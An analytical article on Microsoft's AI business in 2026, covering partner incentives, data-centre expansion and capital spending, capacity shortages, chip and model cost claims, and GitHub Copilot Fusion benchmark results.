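Microsoft has more than 500,000 partners, according to *AI 먼저 써본 기업이 더 번다"…MS, 50만 파트너사에 '고객 제로' 전략 제시* (남, 2026). Resellers sell Microsoft's licences, often to small firms that Microsoft's sales staff wouldn't contact, and earn a margin, incentive payments and support fees. Consultancies charge for designing and building systems. Software companies sell their own products that run on Azure, and pay Microsoft for the computing.

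Unilever, the maker of soaps and foods, is a customer of the second kind of business. The consultancy Capgemini built it a system of several agents on Azure's OpenAI service to increase sales through better conversations with customers. At an Ignite session, Microsoft said the system personalises replies on messaging platforms and brings in colleagues through Teams. Similarly, the consultancy Noventiq worked on GrandChef, a shopping assistant in the app of the grocer Grandiose. Microsoft says GrandChef runs on Azure services that add computing power when more shoppers use it. Noventiq collects a fee for the work, and Microsoft is paid for as long as people use the assistant.

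Unique AI, a Swiss software company, earns part of that continuing income. It sells wealth managers agents that prepare client meetings, check risks and draft reports, while people make the decisions. More than 20,000 people use its platform, which runs on Azure, according to Moneycab's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). This is the sort of business Nadella has in mind in the letter, since Unique AI knows things about Swiss finance that Microsoft has little reason to learn.

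Microsoft now wants partners to move into running agents, securing them and controlling their costs. It also wants them to be "customer zero", using AI in their own work first and selling from that experience. The advice is sensible, but it also makes partners customers. Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro, three Indian firms that sell Microsoft's technology to others, each bought at least 60,000 Copilot seats in the quarter to June. A partner that spends heavily on Copilot has to win a lot of extra work to profit from the spending.

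### The FY27 partner programme

Nicole Dezen, Microsoft's chief partner officer, presented the programme for the new financial year in July. In an interview with Millward (2026), *Microsoft's Nicole Dezen Unveils New Partner Strategy Built Around AI Transformation*, she described record investment in partners' skills, marketing and joint sales. She estimated the market open to them at more than $1.3 trillion, about four times Microsoft's annual revenue. That figure is what customers might spend, and partners will receive only some of it.

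The main change in incentives is a new Agentic Partner Capability Score, which gives partners points for building agents that count towards payments and badges. Individual engineers can earn a "frontier transformation engineer" badge through certificates and practical training. Dezen called it the highest technical credential open to a partner's staff. Their employer can earn a matching "frontier partner specialization" if it already holds several other specialisations and has shown that it can deliver projects. Large consultancies will find that much easier than a firm of ten people. For resellers that serve small businesses, Microsoft added a Copilot trial, "Copilot in 30", from 1 August. These resellers have many potential customers, because fewer than 7% of Microsoft's roughly 450 million commercial seats have paid Copilot licences (Yeung, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*).

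Licensing consultants Zuman and Meekel write in *Microsoft FY27 incentives* that the incentive programme rewards partners more explicitly for growth, AI adoption and cloud consumption. They advise customers to study it before negotiating, since it shows what partners and Microsoft's account managers will try to sell them.

Rewards for consumption can work against the letter's promise of cheaper results. If a consultancy received 5% of its client's Azure spending, redesigning the client's agents to cut the bill from $100,000 to $60,000 would reduce the consultancy's payment from $5,000 to $3,000. Clients should therefore ask how their advisers are paid. A good consultancy may do the redesign anyway and charge for the advice, or expect the client to spend the savings on more agents.

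### What partners say, and what they have to worry about

Partners who talk to the trade press are mostly positive, as expected of firms that depend on Microsoft for business. Paul Ponzeka, chief technology officer of the New York provider Abacus, told Millward that one of the more compelling opportunities was Azure Virtual Desktop, which lets employees use Windows on a remote computer. Zac Paulson of ABM Technology Group in North Dakota told CRN that demand for security was high because AI had "notched up the threats". He was impressed by Copilot's progress, but he also mentioned selling Teams as a phone system and customers' relief at not having "27 different places" to go for technology. Neither man described building agents as his main source of new business, though two firms are weak evidence about half a million partners.

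In July Microsoft became a large competitor to consultancies by launching Frontier Co., a division that places its own engineers with customers to build AI systems. According to Hale (2026), in *Microsoft is spending $2.5bn on deploying AI engineers to its customers*, the company is spending $2.5 billion on the division. Microsoft plans for it to have 6,000 experts. During a year of trials, its engineers completed over 330 projects for 164 customers, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the London Stock Exchange Group. That is a tiny part of the work available, but these are the clients that big consultancies most want. Dezen responds to this competition by saying that partners' engineers can now train by the same methods as Frontier Co.'s.

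Software companies face a different threat. *‘Agents are very harsh customers’* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who runs Copilot, expects most business software to end up being used by agents instead of directly by people. An employee who has spent years learning a program will resist changing it, which lets its maker charge more, but an agent can switch to a cheaper program that does the same job. Lamanna concludes that many applications will lose pricing power. If he is right, some of what Microsoft's software partners now earn will go to their customers or to whoever supplies the agent, which will often be Microsoft.

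Model makers that sell through Foundry have their own reason for caution. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that Microsoft has taught its sales teams to put Copilot and its own models first. Customers can still choose any model in the catalogue, but the salespeople advising them may favour Microsoft's.

Resellers are preparing for a change in billing. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that usage-based charges for some services under the Copilot licence for smaller businesses will be on by default. Resellers usually have to explain unexpected bills to customers.

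Products built on Microsoft 365 can fail when it does. On 12 November, five days before Ignite, a failure disrupted Outlook, Copilot and parts of Teams around the world. Frontier Research's *Microsoft 365 outage exposes enterprise AI dependencies* (2026) describes how it also impaired the connectors through which OpenAI's and Anthropic's products reach customers' Microsoft 365 data. A company that used several models could still find its agents cut off from its email and documents, because those were all in Microsoft 365. Nadella began his Ignite keynote by acknowledging the failure and saying that Microsoft had work to do.

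## What is Microsoft building, and who gets to use it?

In the letter, Nadella promises to bring computing capacity online faster, and Open Magazine treats expanding infrastructure as one of the main parts of his strategy. On Microsoft's earnings calls, he and chief financial officer Amy Hood give the figures and explain how they allocate computing capacity when there isn't enough for everyone.

### How much is Microsoft building?

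Nadella said on the October call that Microsoft added 24 data centres on five continents from July to September 2026. It had added 31 in the previous three months and 88 in all of FY26. The company ran more than 400 when he wrote his 2025 letter, so the total is probably around 500.

Data centres vary so much in size that their number is a poor measure of computing power. The industry usually measures capacity by the electricity a site can draw. Microsoft added just over two gigawatts in FY25, according to its 2025 letter. In 2026 it added about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, in each of the first two quarters. Nadella said in July that Microsoft would roughly double its capacity in two years. In October he gave the number of new buildings but not their capacity in gigawatts, so it is hard to tell whether the pace has held.

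The biggest sites use a design called Fairwater. In *AI*, Parekh quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who visited one and wrote that each holds hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's AI chips. Together, the linked buildings will draw more than two gigawatts. The Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened in April 2026, six weeks early. Parekh writes that a gigawatt of AI capacity cost more than $50 billion as of 2025. At that price, adding a gigawatt every quarter would cost at least $200 billion a year, a little more than Microsoft expects to spend in 2026. Some of its new capacity is for ordinary computing, which costs less.

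### Chips and buildings

Microsoft's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets, was $41 billion from April to June and $45.2 billion from July to September. The company divides this spending into short-lived and long-lived assets. Short-lived assets are mostly GPUs, the chips that do the heavy computation for AI, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run databases and other software that AI agents use. Servers last six years on average, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. Long-lived assets are mainly land and buildings.

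The table's figures for July to September 2025 come from CIO Dive, and those for the following quarter come from Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q2 FY 2026*. The rest are Microsoft's own.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Share spent on short-lived assets |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | nearly $35 billion | about half |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | about two-thirds |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | about two-thirds |
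| April–June 2026 | $41 billion | about two-thirds |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three-quarters |

Spending on chips and related equipment therefore roughly doubled in a year, from about $17 billion a quarter to $34 billion. The amount of computing Microsoft bought grew by less, because memory and other components have become more expensive. Buildings earn nothing until they are equipped, so a company that has put up a lot of them would be expected to spend next on equipment. Hood says that spending on short-lived assets such as these is the part that tracks revenue.

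She also thinks this mix protects Microsoft against a slump. When an analyst asked in July what would happen if the industry had built too much, she replied that Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips, the largest cost, and delay many of the buildings. That would help with equipment the company hasn't yet ordered, but not with chips already in place, which lose value whether or not anyone uses them, or with rent that Microsoft has agreed to pay for years. Hood said in January that the company buys its GPUs to fulfil contracts that customers have already signed. This reduces the risk only if those customers can pay, and Futurum Group reports that OpenAI alone accounted at the time for about 45% of the value of contracts Microsoft had yet to deliver.

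### Why the forecast for 2026 fell twice

In April, Microsoft (2026) forecast capital expenditure of roughly $190 billion for the calendar year, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. The forecast had fallen to about $175 billion by July and about $170 billion by October.

The July reduction came from a change in accounting. From the start of FY27, Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, which it said better reflected its experience. This affects data centres that it leases from other companies. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's useful life, commonly three-quarters or more, counts as a finance lease, which is treated much like a purchase with borrowed money. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the same contract can become an operating lease,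 which is treated as ordinary rent.

Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capital expenditure on the day the lease begins, and leaves operating leases out. A 15-year lease worth $1 billion would have added $1 billion to capital expenditure under the old assumption, but may add nothing under the new one, even though Microsoft occupies the same building and pays the same rent. Hood told investors in July that this was the only change to the plans for 2026, and Huamani reported the same for the Associated Press. The change makes later figures look smaller relative to earlier ones, so a like-for-like comparison of FY27 with FY26 requires adding back the leases that have dropped out.

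The October reduction reflects a real delay. Microsoft had expected to spend over $50 billion from July to September, but some computing capacity it was renting from other firms was delayed. Hood expects those deliveries between January and June 2027, so most of the spending will appear in next year's total. Until then, customers are worse off because they can't use that capacity.

### Why isn't there enough?

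Microsoft has repeatedly pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage. In October 2025 Hood expected it to last until at least June 2026. In April she extended that to at least the end of 2026, and on the latest call she said demand still exceeded supply. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, told customers in July to expect limits on cloud capacity for the foreseeable future. She has covered the company for decades and works for a firm of independent analysts.

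Microsoft has an interest in saying that demand exceeds what it can supply, so outside evidence is useful. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Forecasts Show Data Center Crunch Persisting Into 2026* (2025) cites people who knew the company's internal forecasts and said that many of its American regions were short of space or servers, and that it was restricting new Azure subscriptions in Northern Virginia and Texas. These restrictions suggest the shortage is real, because a company with spare capacity would be unlikely to turn away paying customers in two of its main locations.

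Demand can rise much faster than anyone can build data centres, because a customer can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, while a data centre takes years to plan, connect to electricity and construct. Higher prices would normally close the gap, and Hood said in July that newer contracts account for more expensive components. But customers with existing contracts may still be paying the old prices, and Microsoft wants to keep prices attractive in the long term.

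One quick remedy is to shorten the time between a chip's arrival and its first paid work. Microsoft calls this interval "dock-to-live", and during it staff install the equipment, connect it to power, cooling and the network, and test it. Nadella said Microsoft cut this time by nearly half over FY26 for new GPUs in its largest regions. From July to September, it cut the time by about another 20% for the GB300, a recent Nvidia chip.

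Microsoft doesn't say how many days this saves. Suppose equipment once waited 40 days and now waits 20. If $34 billion of it arrives in a quarter, or about $370 million a day, then roughly $7 billion worth of machines that would have been idle at any moment are now working. Halving the wait again would save only ten days, so the next gain would be smaller. Microsoft is also getting more work out of the machines it already has, and Hood said that in the latest quarter this helped make up for the late deliveries.

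### Renting from other firms

Microsoft also rents computing from "neoclouds", young companies that specialise in AI chips. By November 2025 it had committed more than $60 billion to them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). About $23 billion of that was for Nscale, a British start-up, for the use of some 200,000 GB300 chips in the UK, Norway, Portugal and Texas. This works out at about $115,000 a chip over the life of the agreement, which presumably also covers buildings and Nscale's profit.

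Microsoft pays this mainly for speed. The American Bazaar explains that neoclouds have already secured enough power and chips. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said the company was in "land-grab mode". Renting also leaves more room for customers in Microsoft's own data centres. Parameter reports that Microsoft trained its first in-house foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models, at a site near Portland, Oregon, belonging to the neocloud CoreWeave. Parameter adds that renting lets the company count some of the cost as operating expenses, which is another reason capital expenditure leaves out some of what Microsoft spends on computing.

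Microsoft's access to chips can depend on several other companies, as it does at the Nscale site in Ward County, Texas. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* traces the site to Ionic Digital, which emerged from a cryptocurrency miner's bankruptcy and mined bitcoin there until late 2025. Ionic leased the site to Nscale for ten and a half years. Nscale planned to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips and start serving Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026. If the lease's original 234 megawatts supply all of them, each chip has about 2.25 kilowatts for itself and its share of the cooling and other equipment, as much as a powerful electric heater uses.

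A delay at any of these companies also delays Microsoft. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks reports of widespread data-centre delays are exaggerated, but it finds that new developers often allow too little time for late supplies, bad weather and other common problems. Renting was supposed to be the faster route, but the delays in the latest quarter were in rented capacity. Hood didn't name the firms that delivered late, so the Texas site may not have been one of those delayed.

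### Electricity and the neighbours

Microsoft can buy chips within months, but it may wait much longer for a connection to the electricity grid. It plans a campus of about two gigawatts in Pecos, Texas, as much capacity as it added worldwide in FY25. The campus will first run on an on-site natural gas plant and connect to the grid later, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*. This avoids the wait, but burning gas emits greenhouse gases and pollutes the local air.

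The wider supply of power looks tight. eWeek cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. If the Pecos campus ran at full power all year, it would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours, or 3% of that increase. In the United States, companies have announced about 300 gigawatts of new generating capacity through 2030. The research organisation RAND estimates that this may add only 82 gigawatts of usable supply, because developers will abandon some projects, old plants will close, and some sources don't produce power all the time. New plants may also be far from the data centres that need them.

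Local consent can be as hard to get as power. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Nadella wrote in his letter that month that the company must "earn our permission to operate every day" in every community, according to Telecom Live's *What Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told employees in his annual letter*. At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft made promises to the places that host its data centres, which Ben Thompson of Stratechery summarised as paying its way for electricity, not using water, adding to the tax base and supporting education.

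The promise on electricity responds to a reasonable fear that households will end up paying part of the cost of supplying data centres. A utility that builds new lines and power stations for a data centre may recover the cost from all its customers. Microsoft can prevent that by agreeing to pay higher rates. It has less control over the wholesale price of power, which may rise for everyone when such a large buyer arrives. Modern cooling systems can circulate the same water for a long time, but many power stations also use water.

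Thompson asked why Microsoft didn't simply pay residents a dividend. Nadella said he was "open to all ideas" and accepted that the industry needs permission for what it is building. He criticised the industry's "self-obsession" with its own glory and asked, "if you're not creating opportunity, why would anybody want you to succeed?" A data centre employs many people during construction and far fewer afterwards, so taxes and electricity bills will probably matter more than jobs to most neighbours.

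### One pool of computing

Microsoft treats its running machines as a single pool as far as possible. Nadella calls the fleet "fungible", meaning one part can stand in for another. A GPU might answer Copilot questions during the American working day and run a Foundry customer's agents at night. If each product had its own machines, some would be idle while others were overloaded. Nadella wrote in the 2025 letter that every Azure region could now support liquid cooling, which the hottest AI chips need, so Microsoft has more choice about where to put those chips.

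The pool doesn't suit every job. Training a large model takes many chips with very fast connections between them, so scattered spare machines are of little use for it. A customer may also need its data to stay in a particular country, which rules out machines elsewhere.

Nadella told Thompson in June that Microsoft divides its computing among three "buckets": cloud customers, its own products, and research, which includes training the MAI models. In April, Hood also listed replacing old servers, which uses up new equipment without adding much capacity. Nadella said in October that Microsoft divides its computing by "looking at the demand signal", but neither he nor Hood has published a rule or each use's share.

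The best evidence of the trade-off comes from January 2026, when Microsoft reported that Azure had grown 38% in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for exchange rates. Hood said that growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that arrived in the second half of the year, according to Converge Digest. Azure's revenue averaged about $19 billion a quarter in FY25, so two percentage points would be worth nearly $400 million in one quarter. Microsoft used the chips for its own products and research, so it didn't simply lose this money. Hood said that many went to the AI specialists the company had been hiring. She advised analysts to treat the Azure forecast as a measure of how much capacity Microsoft had allocated to Azure.

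That advice changes how to read Azure's growth, including the 48% in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. During a shortage, growth depends partly on how much capacity Microsoft decides to give its customers. Growth can therefore slow without demand weakening, and it may speed up only because new machines came into service or engineers freed some old ones.

Microsoft seems to favour its own products when it has to choose who gets computing. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that executives told Business Insider in July that Copilot gets computing before Azure customers do. At the same time, Microsoft was raising its cloud staff's sales targets by 30%. In June, Nadella had assured Thompson that Azure's business customers were the last people he wanted to disappoint. Both statements could be true if Microsoft honours existing Azure contracts but makes customers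 wait for new or additional capacity. That would be sensible, since Copilot users notice at once when the assistant stops answering, but it would leave a start-up that wants to grow on Azure worse off than Nadella's assurance implies.

### The labs Microsoft turns away

Nadella has also decided that some customers should get little or nothing. In June he said Microsoft was not selling "raw GPUs" to some "Neolabs", new companies that train AI models. These labs would supply nearly all the software themselves, so Microsoft would earn little beyond rent on the chips.

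Microsoft had this policy before the current shortage. On the October 2024 earnings call that Lockwood quotes, Nadella said Microsoft was already turning this business away because demand for inference was so high. He also cited "adverse selection", the economist's term for a market in which the most eager buyers are the ones a seller should least want. He was referring to technology companies that bought GPUs with venture capital.

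In 2026 Nadella has put more emphasis on scarcity and on spreading the business across many customers. He told Thompson that he wished he could add more Neolabs, but "we just cannot". In October he said that selling a lot of capacity to four customers might produce a few quarters of growth, but he didn't regard that as a business. He added that Microsoft was still open to large buyers and might sell them some capacity at the right price.

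Microsoft still depends on some very large buyers. An analyst on the October call put OpenAI's share of revenue in the latest quarter at 11%, and Hood said an unnamed customer had just made another large commitment to Azure. Nadella is refusing to add many more customers of this kind, but he is not refusing to serve them altogether. Microsoft said in July that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's FY26 revenue came from customers other than the leading model developers, so the business is already fairly broad.

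Neither Nadella nor Hood has said how much revenue the refusals cost. The "over 40" figure from January covers chips that Microsoft kept for itself, so it doesn't answer the question. The cost is probably well below what the labs would have paid, since in a shortage somebody else uses the chips. If a lab offered $3 an hour for a GPU and a retailer paid $2.50, Microsoft would give up 50 cents an hour by choosing the retailer, and might earn that back by selling the retailer a database. The loss would be much larger if Microsoft could have rented or built extra capacity for the labs at a profit. Nadella answered "Not really" when Thompson asked him whether Microsoft had underinvested.

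### Data that has to stay at home

Governments, banks and hospitals may be unable to use a data centre in another country, even if it has spare capacity. Nadella said in July that "AI sovereignty", a customer's control over where its AI runs and who can interfere with it, was an increasing concern. Building data centres on five continents helps Microsoft address this concern, as does renting capacity. Parameter reports that Microsoft's agreements with Nscale in the UK and Norway support AI services in those markets.

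Storing data within its borders doesn't by itself give a foreign government control over it, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even when the data is abroad. Microsoft Sovereign Cloud lets customers choose how isolated their systems are. In July Microsoft announced that it would bring models from Mistral, a French company, to the service, where customers can run them in the public cloud, in an environment they control, or on systems with no outside connection. A defence ministry that chose a disconnected system could use a Mistral model without sending its documents to either company.

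The more separate a customer's systems are, the less it benefits from the shared pool. If the ministry's agents are idle at night, Microsoft can't use their chips to serve Copilot users elsewhere, and the ministry can't use other customers' chips when it is busy. It therefore needs enough machines of its own for its busiest day, and has to pay for them all year.

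## How does Microsoft plan to make AI cheaper to run?

Machines like the ministry's cost money even when they're idle, which raises the cost of each token they produce. Microsoft can lower that cost by keeping its machines busier, buying or designing chips that do more for the same money, running smaller models, and sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. Nadella and Hood report progress on all of these, but most of their figures come from Microsoft's own measurements and often lack a clear baseline.

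### What a token costs

A chip produces each token by running calculations on the model's parameters, the internal numbers set in training. A common rule of thumb is two calculations per parameter, so a model with 5 billion parameters needs about 10 billion calculations per token, and one with 500 billion needs a hundred times as many. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, which narrows the gap.

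The price of that chip time depends on the machines, the building around them, the electricity and how much of the time the machines are working. If a site costs *M* a year for machines, *B* for buildings and *E* for electricity, could produce *T* tokens a year at full capacity, and is busy for a share *u* of the time, each token costs roughly

(*M* + *B* + *E*) / (*uT*).

Parekh's figure for a gigawatt of AI capacity is $50 billion. If $35 billion of that pays for machines that last six years and $15 billion for buildings that last 25, the machines cost about $5.8 billion a year and the buildings $0.6 billion. At full power the site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $0.5 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. Machines therefore make up about five-sixths of the total and electricity less than a tenth. The split and the electricity price are assumptions,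 and the total excludes interest, staff and repairs, but machines would be the largest cost on any plausible figures. Each token would cost nearly twice as much if the site were busy only half the time.

Electricity matters more than you would expect from its share of the bill, because Microsoft often can't get more of it. When the grid connection limits a site's computing, a chip that produces more tokens per watt lets Microsoft sell more tokens from that site.

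### Microsoft's own chips

Microsoft designs AI chips called Maia and uses them alongside chips from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia makes a large profit on each chip it sells, which Microsoft avoids paying when it uses Maia. But Microsoft has to pay to design its own chips, which is worthwhile only if it uses a lot of them. Developers have also written much of the world's AI software for Nvidia's chips. This is less of an obstacle to using Maia for Copilot and Teams, because Microsoft controls their software. By July, the current chip, Maia 200, was running OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own.

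In October Nadella said that Maia 200 was delivering "up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt" in Teams and Copilot. If he meant 1.7 times as many, each token uses 1/1.7 as much energy, a saving of 41%. Electricity is about 7.5% of the cost in the example above, so the energy saving would make a token about 3% cheaper. At a site with a fixed power supply, the cost of the building is also spread over more tokens, which brings the total cost saving to nearly 7%. Any further saving depends on the price of the chips. Nadella didn't say which hardware he was comparing Maia with, and "up to" implies that the usual gain is smaller.

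In July, Nadella gave a figure that is more useful for judging cost. He said Maia 200 offered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet, which works out at about 23% less money for the same work. Microsoft measured this itself and didn't say whether the dollars cover only the machines or also the power and buildings.

Nadella expects the next chip, Maia 300, to produce 40% more tokens per watt than leading GPU-based systems, which would cut energy per token by about 29%. This is a smaller gain than the 1.7 times figure, probably because he was using a tougher comparison. Nvidia and AMD keep improving their chips too, so Maia has to keep up with them to go on saving money. Microsoft has just received its first GPUs from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation.

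### More work from the same machines

Microsoft increased its Copilot throughput, the amount of work its machines do in a given time, by over 50% between the June and September quarters. If the same machines do 1.5 times the work, the machine cost of each piece of work falls by a third. In July, Nadella had reported a fourfold increase since the start of the year. If both figures measure the same thing, a machine now does about six times as much Copilot work as it did at the start of the year, but he hasn't defined the measure, so they may not be comparable.

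Such large gains are possible because, when producing a token, an AI chip often spends longer reading the model's parameters from memory than doing the calculations. An operator can process requests from 30 users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. It can save the results of processing text that many requests share, such as Copilot's standing instructions. It can also store each parameter with fewer digits, at some risk to accuracy. These methods are standard in the industry, and Microsoft hasn't said how much each contributed to its gains. Processing many requests together can slow down individual answers, but Microsoft cut Copilot's response time by 25% in the quarter to June, so it doesn't seem to have increased throughput by making users wait longer.

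Nadella credits the gains to work on data-centre design, chips, systems, software and models. Some of the 50% may therefore come from Maia or smaller models, so multiplying it by the savings claimed for those could count the same improvement twice.

Microsoft also found CPU capacity that it wasn't fully using and sold it. If a group of CPUs is busy 75% of the time instead of 60%, each unit of work costs a fifth less. These gains are limited, because CPUs can't be busy more than 100% of the time and operators need spare capacity for sudden demand. Hood said that her engineers' efficiency gains are "ground out every week", that some ideas fail, and that the results are hard to predict. She is still relying on more gains to reach her forecast of 49–50% growth for Azure in the last quarter of 2026.

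### Smaller models, a few months later

Nadella wants the MAI models to match leading models within three to six months of their release, "at a fraction of the training cost". A company that follows others can spend less because it already knows what is possible and, to some extent, which methods work. Microsoft says its new base model, which it calls both MAI-Base-2 and MAI-2 Base, used computing 4 to 12 times more efficiently in training than the open-weight models Microsoft tested.

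Training is a fixed cost, so the amount it adds to the cost of each token depends on how much people use the model. If a company spends $500 million training a model that processes 500 trillion tokens, training adds $1 per million tokens. Cutting the training bill to a quarter would save 75 cents per million tokens, or $7.50 if the model had a tenth of the use. Cheaper training is therefore especially valuable to a company whose models have fewer users than OpenAI's.

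Smaller models generally cost less to run. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model that Microsoft released in June, has just 5 billion parameters, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026). Microsoft says the model beat Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on all four coding tests the company ran. Nadella said it matches GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at much lower cost. A small model can do well when it is trained for a narrow range of work, and Microsoft reports its biggest savings on such work. A voice model reduced GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and customer service, and an image model reduced them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. Scanning code for security flaws is harder, and the saving there was 18% per scan.

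Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, defends this specialisation as a way to catch up with competitors while spending less, according to 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2 挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with Reuters. He was speaking at the launch of MAI-Code-2, the company's model for demanding programming. The Chinese technology site DoNews reports that in Microsoft's tests the model cost an average of $0.309 a task, against $0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In those tests, its performance was about 98% of Sol's and 96% of Opus's, while its cost was about 5% of Opus's.

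The comparison with Opus is the less impressive of the two, because on the same figures a developer who switched from Opus to Sol would save 88% and lose only about 2% of the performance, without using a Microsoft model. MAI-Code-2 itself accounts for the further drop from 76 cents to 31. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, the cloud engineer Aleinikov (2026) also questions the 5% claim, pointing to the model's list prices and to a "cliff" in its results on SWE-Atlas, a test that includes questions about how a body of code works.

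Microsoft put the cost of the smaller MAI-Code-2 Flash at $0.052 a task, 65% of the cost of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, but that was during a half-price promotion. At full price, a task would cost about $0.104, some 30% more than with Luna. The Microsoft model passed more of the tests, 61.0% against 55.1%, but not enough to make up for its higher full price.

There is some evidence for the three-to-six-month target. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on a test OpenAI had published of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suleyman called this "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. GitHub began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to Copilot users on 9 July (GitHub, 2026). Less than four months later, on 28 October, Microsoft said it had finished the main stage of training its own model. But Microsoft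 still has to turn that base model into products, and OpenAI's newest models already score below 0.8. On 17 November, the day MAI-Code-2 came out, GitHub also added GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer version of the model Microsoft had used for comparison.

Suleyman's score is on a test that OpenAI designed, but Microsoft ran most of the other comparisons itself. The company said in June that people preferred its MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) noted that this claim still needed neutral replication. Use within Microsoft's products is indirect evidence that the models are good enough for some work. MAI-Code-1-Flash had 3 million users on GitHub Copilot in one month. Unilever has also trained an MAI model on the records of an agent system it first built with leading models.

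Small models also let Microsoft move work from its own machines to customers' PCs. Nadella wants Windows PCs to provide "unmetered" intelligence, and says new laptops can run last year's leading models. Each answer then costs Microsoft nothing, because the customer has bought a more powerful PC and pays for the electricity.

### Choosing a model for each task

Many people use a stronger model than they need. An AT&T engineer quoted in GitHub's (2026) launch announcement said that developers would pick a powerful model for a hard task and then forget to switch back. Model routing avoids this by having software choose the model. Routing was already common before the letter. GitHub Copilot's automatic mode handled more than 9 billion requests in June, according to IT Brief UK, and Nadella said in October that 90% of queries to Microsoft's main Copilot used a similar mode.

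GitHub's newer system, Copilot Fusion, released on 28 October, can also combine models within a task. It works in three ways. In the simplest, one model does the whole task. In a "critique", one model writes a draft, a second reviews it and the first revises it. In a "cascade", a cheap model does the task first and another model checks the result. If the second model rejects it, a stronger model starts from scratch.

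The savings from a cascade depend on how often the cheap model succeeds. If the first attempt and the check cost *a*, the strong model costs *b*, and the judge accepts a share *p* of first attempts, the average cost is

*a* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With *a* at $1 and *b* at $6, a 70% acceptance rate gives an average of $2.80, less than half the price of always using the strong model. At 10% the average is $6.40, so the cascade costs more than using the strong model alone. The judge also has to be good, because accepting faulty work lowers the bill but leaves the customer to deal with the mistakes later.

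Nadella told investors that Fusion delivers the quality of leading models "up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost". Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, traces the 77% to GitHub's own trials on a test called DeepSWE, where it was the largest saving, not the average. The 40% is also GitHub's measurement. On the day of the launch, Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, found a smaller saving. Its *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Fusion's highest setting averaged $5.59 a task, 51% less than the $11.42 for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 5.5. On the earnings call that afternoon, Nadella mentioned the firm's results and then said developers could get such performance "75% cheaper".

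Later results have been better for Microsoft. GitHub (2026) reported in November that Fusion led a public ranking for Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests agents on hard command-line tasks. In December, Fusion came first in an updated version of the Artificial Analysis index, costing $4.13 a task compared with $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5, according to 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026). The table also includes the tests of an early version that GitHub published in *Project HydraFusion*.

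| Test | Compared with | Cost of a task | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, three tests of the early version | Claude Opus 5 | 36–67% lower | from 1.5 points lower to 4.9 higher |
| GitHub, DeepSWE | comparable leading models | up to 77% lower | up to 8.7 points higher |
| Artificial Analysis, October | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 51% lower | 2 points lower |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | Opus 5.5 | 57% lower | 5.4 points higher |
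| Artificial Analysis, December | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 67% lower | first in the ranking |

The results are strong evidence that Fusion can halve the cost of using Opus for programming with little or no loss of quality, but weaker evidence that it beats every alternative. Opus is an expensive model to compare against, as the MAI figures showed. Fusion also led Google's agent by only one point in December, 60 to 59. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks and makes up a third of the index, so solving two more tasks would raise an agent's score by one point.

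Quality also varies with the kind of work. In October, Fusion came first on command-line tasks with 71 points, but it scored 51 on FrontierCode, which tests changes to existing software, while Claude Code scored 56. It did comparatively poorly on questions about code. GitHub also tuned the early version on the same three tests it used to report the results, which tends to inflate scores, although one of the tests was drawn from real Copilot sessions.

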